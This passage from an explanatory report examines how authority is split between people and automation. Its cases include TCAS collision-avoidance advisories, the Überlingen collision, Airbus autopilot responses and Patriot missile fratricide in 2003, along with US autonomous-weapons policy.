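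For situations like the one close to V1, Inagaki and his colleagues added a level to the ten-level scale, between level 6, where the person has a limited time to veto, and level 7, where the computer acts and then reports what it did. At the new level, 6.5, the computer announces what it will do and then does it. The person cannot veto the action, but the announcement should reduce the chance of a surprise.

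Surprise can be deadly if the operator starts to work against the automation. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in Japan, accidentally switched on a mode meant for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots pushed the nose down to land. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. In Olson's account, the pilots did not understand what the autopilot was doing, and its design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. A clear announcement might have reduced their confusion, but it would not have restored their authority to stop the action.

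The main difficulty with level 6.5 is that the captain remains responsible for the flight but loses the power to reject one of its most important decisions. Olson calls such a split between responsibility and authority a double bind of its own and argues that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a pilot may have good reason to override. Inagaki limits the loss of authority to moments when human hesitation is likely to do more harm. That is a reasonable compromise if the system can detect engine failures reliably, but a high rate of false warnings would weaken the case because nobody would have time to reject them.

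### How far simulator results carry over

The drone comparison had twelve participants and the free-flight discussion had six. Samples this small can show that a problem exists, but they are poor for measuring how common it is. For example, if each person had only a 61 per cent chance of catching a mistake, all six would still catch it about one time in twenty, so a perfect result from six people does not establish that a design is safe. Repeating the task many times with the same six people helps somewhat, but it does not show how other people would behave.

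The 757 experiment was larger, with 30 qualified pilots and 240 descents, but every descent contained a conflict. On a real route, a pilot may approve clearances for months without meeting one. Pilots who find a problem in the first few simulated descents may start looking for more, and if so, they would do worse in ordinary service. Pilots in a simulator also have no fear of crashing, which might make them less careful than they would be in the air. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the simulator alone which is stronger.

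Dekker and Woods defend their study by arguing that research on a system that does not yet exist should use realistic problems and people with real expertise, even if the equipment is only a drawing, because waiting for the finished system would leave less chance to change it. That is a good reason to run such studies early and take the difficulties they uncover seriously, but a discussion of one radio failure can't be used to estimate how often controllers would intervene too late. The drone studies do compare designs under controlled conditions, but they use a simplified task with short sessions, where a wrong decision only loses the operator points.

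## Collision-avoidance advisories in airliners

Radar recordings show how pilots respond to automated advice on ordinary flights, where conflicts are rare and a mistake can be fatal. The advice comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a computer on airliners that tracks other aircraft and recommends a climb or descent if one comes too close. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, calls TCAS a last-resort safety net in its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022). Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS works independently of them in case they fail.

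### From the first warning to the manoeuvre

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. As Harman explained in *TCAS* (1989), the computer uses the time each reply takes to calculate that aircraft's distance. It reads the altitude from a code in the reply and finds the direction with a special antenna.

If the other aircraft is getting close, the pilots hear a recorded voice say "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not yet to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a cockpit display marks the vertical speed to fly. The advice never involves turning. A pilot who is climbing or descending quickly towards an assigned altitude may hear "level off" instead.

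When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each computer then reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen its advice ("increase climb"), weaken it or reverse its direction.

In its original form TCAS is an advisory design, so the aircraft stays on its existing path if the pilots do nothing. The pilots have to respond and carry out the manoeuvre in the time left before the aircraft meet. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, give the standard assumption from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then changes vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. "Climb" and "descend" advisories both require a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Reaching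 that speed from level flight takes another 3.1 seconds, so a pilot who responds as assumed can take slightly more than eight seconds to comply.

If two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and are 36 seconds from meeting, a pilot who responds as assumed gains about 40 feet of vertical separation while accelerating and then 25 feet every second. The total is about 740 feet by the time the aircraft would have met.

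| What the second pilot does while the first descends as advised | Vertical separation when they meet |
|---|---|
| Climbs as advised | About 1,470 feet |
| Climbs as advised, but ten seconds late | About 1,220 feet |
| Does nothing | About 740 feet |
| Descends at the same time and rate as the first | None |

The first crew does the same thing in every row, but its protection depends on what the pilot of the other aircraft does. The first aircraft's computer can detect that the other pilot is not complying only by tracking the other aircraft's altitude, and by then a stronger or reversed advisory has less time to work.

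### The Überlingen collision

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, two aircraft controlled from Zurich were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. The other was a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The Tupolev's commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat who was in charge of the flight.

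The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, cockpit voice recordings and radar data. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half before the first warning. The Boeing's copilot had just handed over control to go to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
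|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb". The crew is already starting to descend |
| 34 | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
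| 30 | | The commander pulls back on the control column, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 27 | | The commander pushes the column forward again |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot repeats that it says "climb" |
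| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew heard the TCAS advisory to climb, discussed it and briefly began to act on it. But a controller had told them to descend seven seconds before the advisory, and they had already pushed the nose down when it came. They had not acknowledged his instruction over the radio, which may be why he repeated it. He did so one second after the commander had eased the descent, and the repeated instruction probably persuaded the crew to keep descending.

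The controller then made things worse by telling the crew that the other traffic was at their two o'clock, to the right, when the Boeing was on their left. The instructor asked where it was, and the navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The controller's screen did not show what either TCAS unit had advised.

The Boeing's crew began to comply within about two seconds, but the aircraft still collided. If the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Boeing's first descent would have taken it roughly 700 feet below, so the Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller was worse than doing nothing. The two computers had coordinated their advice correctly, but neither reversed the direction of its advice, even while both aircraft were descending.

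The BFU listed as immediate causes that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating a practice in which one controller worked alone at night while the other rested. Incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS were a further cause.

### Which instruction to obey

At the time of the Überlingen collision, the rules did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers interpreted ICAO's ambiguous regulations in different ways. One passage in the Tupolev's operations manual stressed the role of air traffic control and called TCAS an additional aid, while another prohibited manoeuvres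 against a TCAS advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* says that pilots trained in the United States had always followed TCAS over the controller.

A near-collision in Japan had exposed the same problem 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told one, a Boeing 747, to descend when he meant the other, a DC-10. TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The pilots avoided a collision by sight at the last moment, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747.

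Under ICAO rules clarified in 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre against it. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops instructing that aircraft to change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. According to OPSGROUP, an association for people in flight operations, pilots may depart from an advisory only when the aircraft faces a more serious danger, such as hitting terrain or stalling.

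These rules greatly reduced the pilot's discretion, because a pilot no longer needs to weigh the controller's instruction against the computer's advisory. They did not change what the machine does, and the aircraft still stays on its path until somebody moves the controls.

Engineers also changed the software in a new version, 7.1, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (2009). They improved the logic for reversing an advisory, which matters when two aircraft are descending together. They also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust", an instruction to climb or descend more slowly that pilots kept getting backwards. Learmount, in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, describes an Airbus A319 pilot who heard it during a climb and climbed much faster. The new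 instruction is "level off, level off", so the pilot no longer has to work out which way to adjust.

### How often pilots comply

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate of mid-air collisions between airliners at about one per 100 million flight hours. That was roughly a tenth of the 1970 rate, although jets were flying more than four times as many hours. Yet in radar data from the Boston area, only about 13 per cent of pilots' responses to "climb" advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. About 63 per cent went in the right direction but too slowly or weakly, and 24 per cent went the wrong way. The low collision rate is therefore not evidence that pilots follow advisories well.

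European results from the following decade looked better but still worried officials. Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action. For follow-up advisories, the figure was 36 per cent.

The most detailed official figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski, who used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. They left out advisories shorter than eight seconds, because the pilot might not have had a chance to respond, and assessed the rest in two ways.

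Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. For a "climb" advisory, that speed is 1,500 feet per minute, with a tolerance of 300. Method B checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as it could in those eight seconds, allowing five to react and three to accelerate.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
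|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The very large difference in opposite responses is mostly due to how the two methods define them. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the pilot hears "level off". The pilot takes five seconds to react and spends three slowing the climb, at which point the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. This is exactly the response ICAO assumes, but Method A can class it as opposite because the aircraft has not stopped climbing. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot has changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

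In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the pilots' and controllers' associations missed this distinction and warned that 34 per cent of aircraft had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Most of those aircraft were probably still slowing down. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B and planned to add it in 2025 to the data service its members use to monitor their pilots.

Even by the more generous method, compliance was poor for the advisories that require the most from the pilot. After eight seconds, pilots were correctly following about 30 per cent of "climb" advisories and 34 per cent of "descend" advisories, compared with well over 60 per cent of "level off" advisories. In 38 cases, an aircraft in level flight received a "climb" or "descend" advisory. Only two of the pilots followed it correctly, and 24 showed no response. The group is small, but a response is easy to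 detect when the aircraft starts from level flight.

Slow reactions do not explain all of this. Of the 35 pilots who had not responded to a "climb" advisory after eight seconds, 13 no longer had an active advisory four seconds later. Of the other 22, 20 had still not responded and two had started to move the wrong way.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why compliance was poor. A common explanation is that pilots ignore the advice when they can see the other aircraft, which is easier at low altitude, but compliance was also poor at high altitude. Training may be part of the problem. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practised the rarer and harder advisories, including those that send an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous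 five years.

The radar data have limits too. The tracking system's estimates of vertical speed can be wrong, and it updates every four seconds, so a measurement at eight seconds is rather rough. Recordings from the aircraft would be better, but for commercial and legal reasons researchers generally cannot get them.

Whether pilots followed an advisory also seems to have affected how close the aircraft came. Under Method B, among encounters that brought two aircraft within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, the average vertical gap after a "climb" advisory was 625 feet when the pilot followed it and 297 feet when the pilot did not respond. The smallest gap was 24 feet. The first average comes from only two cases and the second from 17, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

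In 84 per cent of encounters with an advisory, only one of the two aircraft received one. If that pilot does nothing, the other crew is not making an avoiding manoeuvre to compensate.

### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

On most airliners, a pilot who receives a resolution advisory must disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus wanted to change this because the pilot had to look at a relatively unfamiliar indicator and make a precise movement under stress, and often overreacted. Airbus says that crews sometimes respond too weakly or too strongly. A conflicting instruction from a controller adds to the confusion, according to *Egis Avia assessed the safety performance of a new function*, an ATC Network notice about Airbus's solution.

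That solution connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it stays on and flies the advised climb or descent. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director, a set of guidance marks on the main display, shows how to follow the advice. The same aircraft therefore has a veto design with the autopilot on and an advisory design with it off.

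As with Inagaki's engine failures on the runway, there is no time for a countdown, so the autopilot begins the manoeuvre at once. The pilot can intervene at any point during it.

The earlier model of consent and veto supports this change of default. An unnecessary climb usually causes a deviation of a few hundred feet and a minor disturbance in the cabin, while failing to make a necessary one may destroy two aircraft. Even if a wrong manoeuvre were as harmful as a missed one, acting by default would do less harm than waiting for consent as long as more than half of the unanswered advisories were right.

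Airbus first certified its autopilot/flight director TCAS function on the A380. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have it, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in service had it.

Evidence on the effect of automatic responses is encouraging but limited. A European research programme tested them in Toulouse, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) gives a response delay of no more than four seconds. That is within the five seconds ICAO allows a pilot, and the autopilot should respond that quickly every time.

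In Pritchett and Fleming's *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs, and automatic responses raised full compliance. But in crossing climbs, where the aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude, automatic responses greatly reduced the share of the advisory period during which the aircraft complied, possibly because some pilots disliked flying towards the other aircraft's altitude and took over. A training programme also improved compliance.

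Radar data have not settled the question. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between aircraft types, but they did not separate Airbuses with the automatic function from those without it. Comparing otherwise similar A320s with and without the function would be much more informative.

The Überlingen collision shows one limit of the new design. Because the Tupolev's crew were already obeying the controller, they switched off the autopilot's control of climb and descent in the same second that TCAS advised a climb. An automatic response could not have flown the climb with that control off. The new default helps a pilot who freezes or hesitates, but it may do little for one who has already decided to do something else.

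Pilots also need to be able to reject an advisory that would take them into a mountain or a stall. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft transmits, so a faulty altimeter in that aircraft could make the advice wrong. A pilot flying by hand can reject such advice by not acting on it. If the autopilot is following the advisory, the pilot has to notice the problem and intervene while the aircraft is already climbing or descending, perhaps after years without an advisory. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, some pilots missed changes made by their own flight computers, which suggests that pilots will sometimes fail to notice and intervene.

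Some airliners fly with TCAS unable to issue resolution advisories. In two weeks of European airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights with TCAS in a mode that gives only traffic advisories and 1,715 with it switched off, out of service or not installed, together about 2 per cent of the flights they examined. They believe most of the first group resulted from crews selecting the wrong mode. The display still shows nearby traffic in that mode, so a crew may not notice that part of the protection is missing.

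Airbus has also tried to reduce the number of advisories. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than half of those in Europe come from two routine situations. In one, an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another cruises 1,000 feet above it. The climbing pilot intends to level off in time, but TCAS projects the climb onwards without accounting for this. A second Airbus function makes the autopilot reduce the climb rate earlier, so no advisory is needed. This spares pilots some alarms that they could learn to dismiss, but it also gives them even less practice at responding to the remaining ones.

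## The Patriot missile system in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. This is a veto design, like that of the Airbus autopilot that follows TCAS advice, but an unnecessary Patriot launch can kill an allied crew. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot battery.

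### From a radar track to a launch

A battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control van where two people run the engagements. The radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer records the object's movement as a track. The computer then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, mainly by how the object flies. It also uses the object's response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio question that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with broken equipment can answer.

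The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to combine it with other information, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and apply the rules of engagement, which state when they may fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). An operator can still abort the missile in flight in either mode.

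John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed human approval to start, then mostly ran the battle by itself. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which to influence a decision without taking over the whole process.

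When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war with too much confidence in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

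In Iraq in 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

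With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, mistakes were hard to avoid. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of them. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed at two, only about one engagement in 450 would have been wrong. The automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

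In the earlier model of consent and veto, an error share of two in 11 means that consent does less harm than veto if a wrong launch is more than 4.5 times as harmful as a missed missile. This threshold is rough because it leaves out any false targets that crews rejected. Veto may still do less harm, because one ballistic missile could kill far more people than a two-seat aircraft carries, and commanders were worried about chemical warheads.

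### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet as it began to descend. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

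The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

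The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The crew did not know the equipment had failed, so they had no reason to follow the procedures for flying home without IFF.

The official accounts disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The RAF board found that they had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the track was visible and the time left after the system classified it. The board's figure is better supported, since its members had witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his in passing as an example of how fast ballistic missile engagements are. The crew might have been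 able to ask somebody else about the track in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile and could have delayed firing, which suggests that a person authorised the shot. The ministry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it means that the battery was working without a direct link to its battalion headquarters. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic" but does not refer to any particular battery. Hawley says that after the Tornado was lost, units found a way to keep the system in automatic mode without it firing at once, which implies that they had been using that mode before. The US Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret, so the public evidence cannot settle the question.

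Whether the system was in semi-automatic or automatic mode matters because the RAF board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In semi-automatic mode, an undecided crew would have gained this extra time by doing nothing, whereas in automatic mode the missile would have fired unless the crew intervened. Waiting was also risky, since a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar.

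### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

In the second kind of mistake, a US aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft, an F-16 fighter, and the pilot responded by attacking its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the Americans in the air believed the battery was an enemy missile system. It lists no deaths from the incident.

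The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the battery's mode or the time available to either side. The mode may not have mattered much, because the Patriot did not fire. Even if a crew must approve every launch, the radar can still track a friendly aircraft, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide whether a missile will follow. The pilot made the misidentification that led to the attack, so a safeguard inside the Patriot van could have helped only by preventing the radar from tracking the aircraft.

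### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which made this an improvised consent design.

On 2 April 2003, a battery's radar picked up interference and the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

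The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by hitting it directly and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought the aircraft down as it returned to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

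The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 study both say the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the computer created a false track and the aircraft was in the wrong place, but the computer had not confused the F/A-18 with anything. Hawley does not say how much time passed between the false track and the launch.

Like the runway changes that deleted pilots' altitude limits, the tactical director's order did more than intended. The director asked for readiness, which also gave the system permission to fire. Because one control served both purposes, its role in authorizing fire looked useless when it was needed.

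An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. His objection is persuasive about the launch itself, since the director had not intended one. Whether the director should have stopped the missile afterwards depends on what his screen showed, which is not public.

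### Hawley's case against blaming the crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They concluded that the crews had done what the Army taught them, and that the Army had given them a supervisory job they were poorly equipped for.

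Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's designers. They automated what they could and left the operators to handle whatever the machine could not. Nobody worked out in detail what that would involve or whether people could do it. Tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified objects. Developers assumed that operators would catch these errors but never tested that assumption, and the crews' training did not include the information about the errors.

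The Army's training and staffing made the problem worse. Instructors taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question, which closely matches the RAF board's description. Training consisted largely of drills that a crew could perform well without understanding why the computer had chosen a target. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them on before they became experts. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he assigns most of the responsibility to the people who designed the system, the training and the jobs.

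He also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If so, the uncertainty about which mode the Tornado battery was in matters less, because an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes gives no more protection than one who never intervenes. The modes still differ when an operator hesitates, but Patriot training discouraged hesitation.

There are two reasons for some caution about this account. Vane did not want another step-by-step examination of the incidents, so the team explained how the Army got into this position rather than what each operator saw and thought. Hawley had also been warning about the automatic mode since 1992 and may have been inclined to find his warnings confirmed. But he made the prediction 11 years before the deaths, and both the RAF board and the Army's own inquiry criticised the training.

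### Equipment, communications and doctrine

Another explanation concerns the information that reached the crews. The RAF board concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly across the campaign. The same weakness had appeared in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

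The battery that shot down the Tornado also had few other ways to check an aircraft's identity. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew contacted their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. Mode 1 codes might have made less difference than the board suggested, because a power failure could have stopped the Tornado's IFF from responding in any mode.

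A third set of causes lay in doctrine and planning. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence on a classification that was too broad. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions into account. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the existing rules and procedures, and its investigators found no negligence (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

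These explanations can be weighed by asking what each remedy would have done in the two fatal incidents. The RAF board supports the first three entries for the Tornado, and the other entries are inferences from the accounts above.

| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Mode 4 IFF | Would have prevented the launch | Little help, because the track was false |
| Better communications | Would probably have helped | Might have exposed the false track, but the order itself came from the battalion |
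| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Might well have prevented the classification | No effect |
| A separate command to approve each launch | Would have helped a hesitant crew if the battery was in automatic mode | Would have let the director prepare the launchers without firing |
| Crews trained to question the system | Might have led the crew to wait | Might have led somebody to check the mode or the track |

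The IFF explanation is strong for the Tornado but weak for the F/A-18. Training appears in both columns, but only as something that might have helped. Even a very good crew in the Tornado incident would have had a threatening symbol, no IFF reply and poor communications. Its best reason to hold fire would have been knowing that the system produced false alarms, which the Army had not taught the crew to recognise. Hawley's argument therefore does more to explain why the last safeguard was weak than why the system needed it.

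*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases for the theory that flaws in how the military buys equipment and develops software contribute to accidents. This is compatible with Hawley's account, since he also complains that the Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and then finds it hard to change course. The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in what they recommend to the Army.

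### What the Army changed

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Since there is often no time to get that approval before a ballistic missile arrives, Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

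For the longer term, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and improving the links between air defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the British recommendations was under way.

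The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley explains that when Weapon Safe is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. A crew can therefore ready its launchers without letting the computer fire on its own. This prevents a repeat of the tactical director's unintended launch, but an operator who trusts every recommendation can still approve a false one.

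Engineers also wrote new software, and the Army tested a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, intended to move the decision from two people in a van to a larger team with a better view of the airspace. A larger team can take longer to agree, so the Army had to find out whether the centre could decide in time. In the test, which Hawley's team observed in 2006, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new design from that of poor preparation.

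Training changed more slowly than equipment. The Army added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a course in which experienced operators gave students repeated practice on difficult cases. The results were good, and units were able to buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. By 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and crews still made the same sorts of mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

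### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, which was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

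Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Patriot's semi-automatic mode seems to fit the first category and its automatic mode the second. Supervised weapons that defend a site against very fast or very large attacks do not need the senior-level review required for many other autonomous weapons.

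The directive calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules are directly relevant to the F/A-18 incident, where a director lost track of the mode. But they set no minimum response time, so a system could comply and still give its operator ten seconds to judge a track that takes a minute to check.

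*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that the people who use the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. But the Patriot crew in the Tornado case followed its rules of engagement and still killed two allies, so those rules can guarantee little.

Hawley is sceptical of such policies in general. Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". In his experience, nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the system. Officials could claim to meet it by having somebody sit at the controls. A stricter test would measure how often trained crews stop a false engagement in the time available, but that would require demanding trials, which Hawley says the Army has often neglected.

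The wording may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. For a Patriot crew, the distinction determines whether the system needs their approval before it fires a missile.

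## Medication alerts and preset orders in hospitals

Hospital clinicians override their software far more often than missile crews do. Over three years, clinicians at one large teaching hospital overrode nearly 340,000 medication alerts, or about 310 a day, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website.

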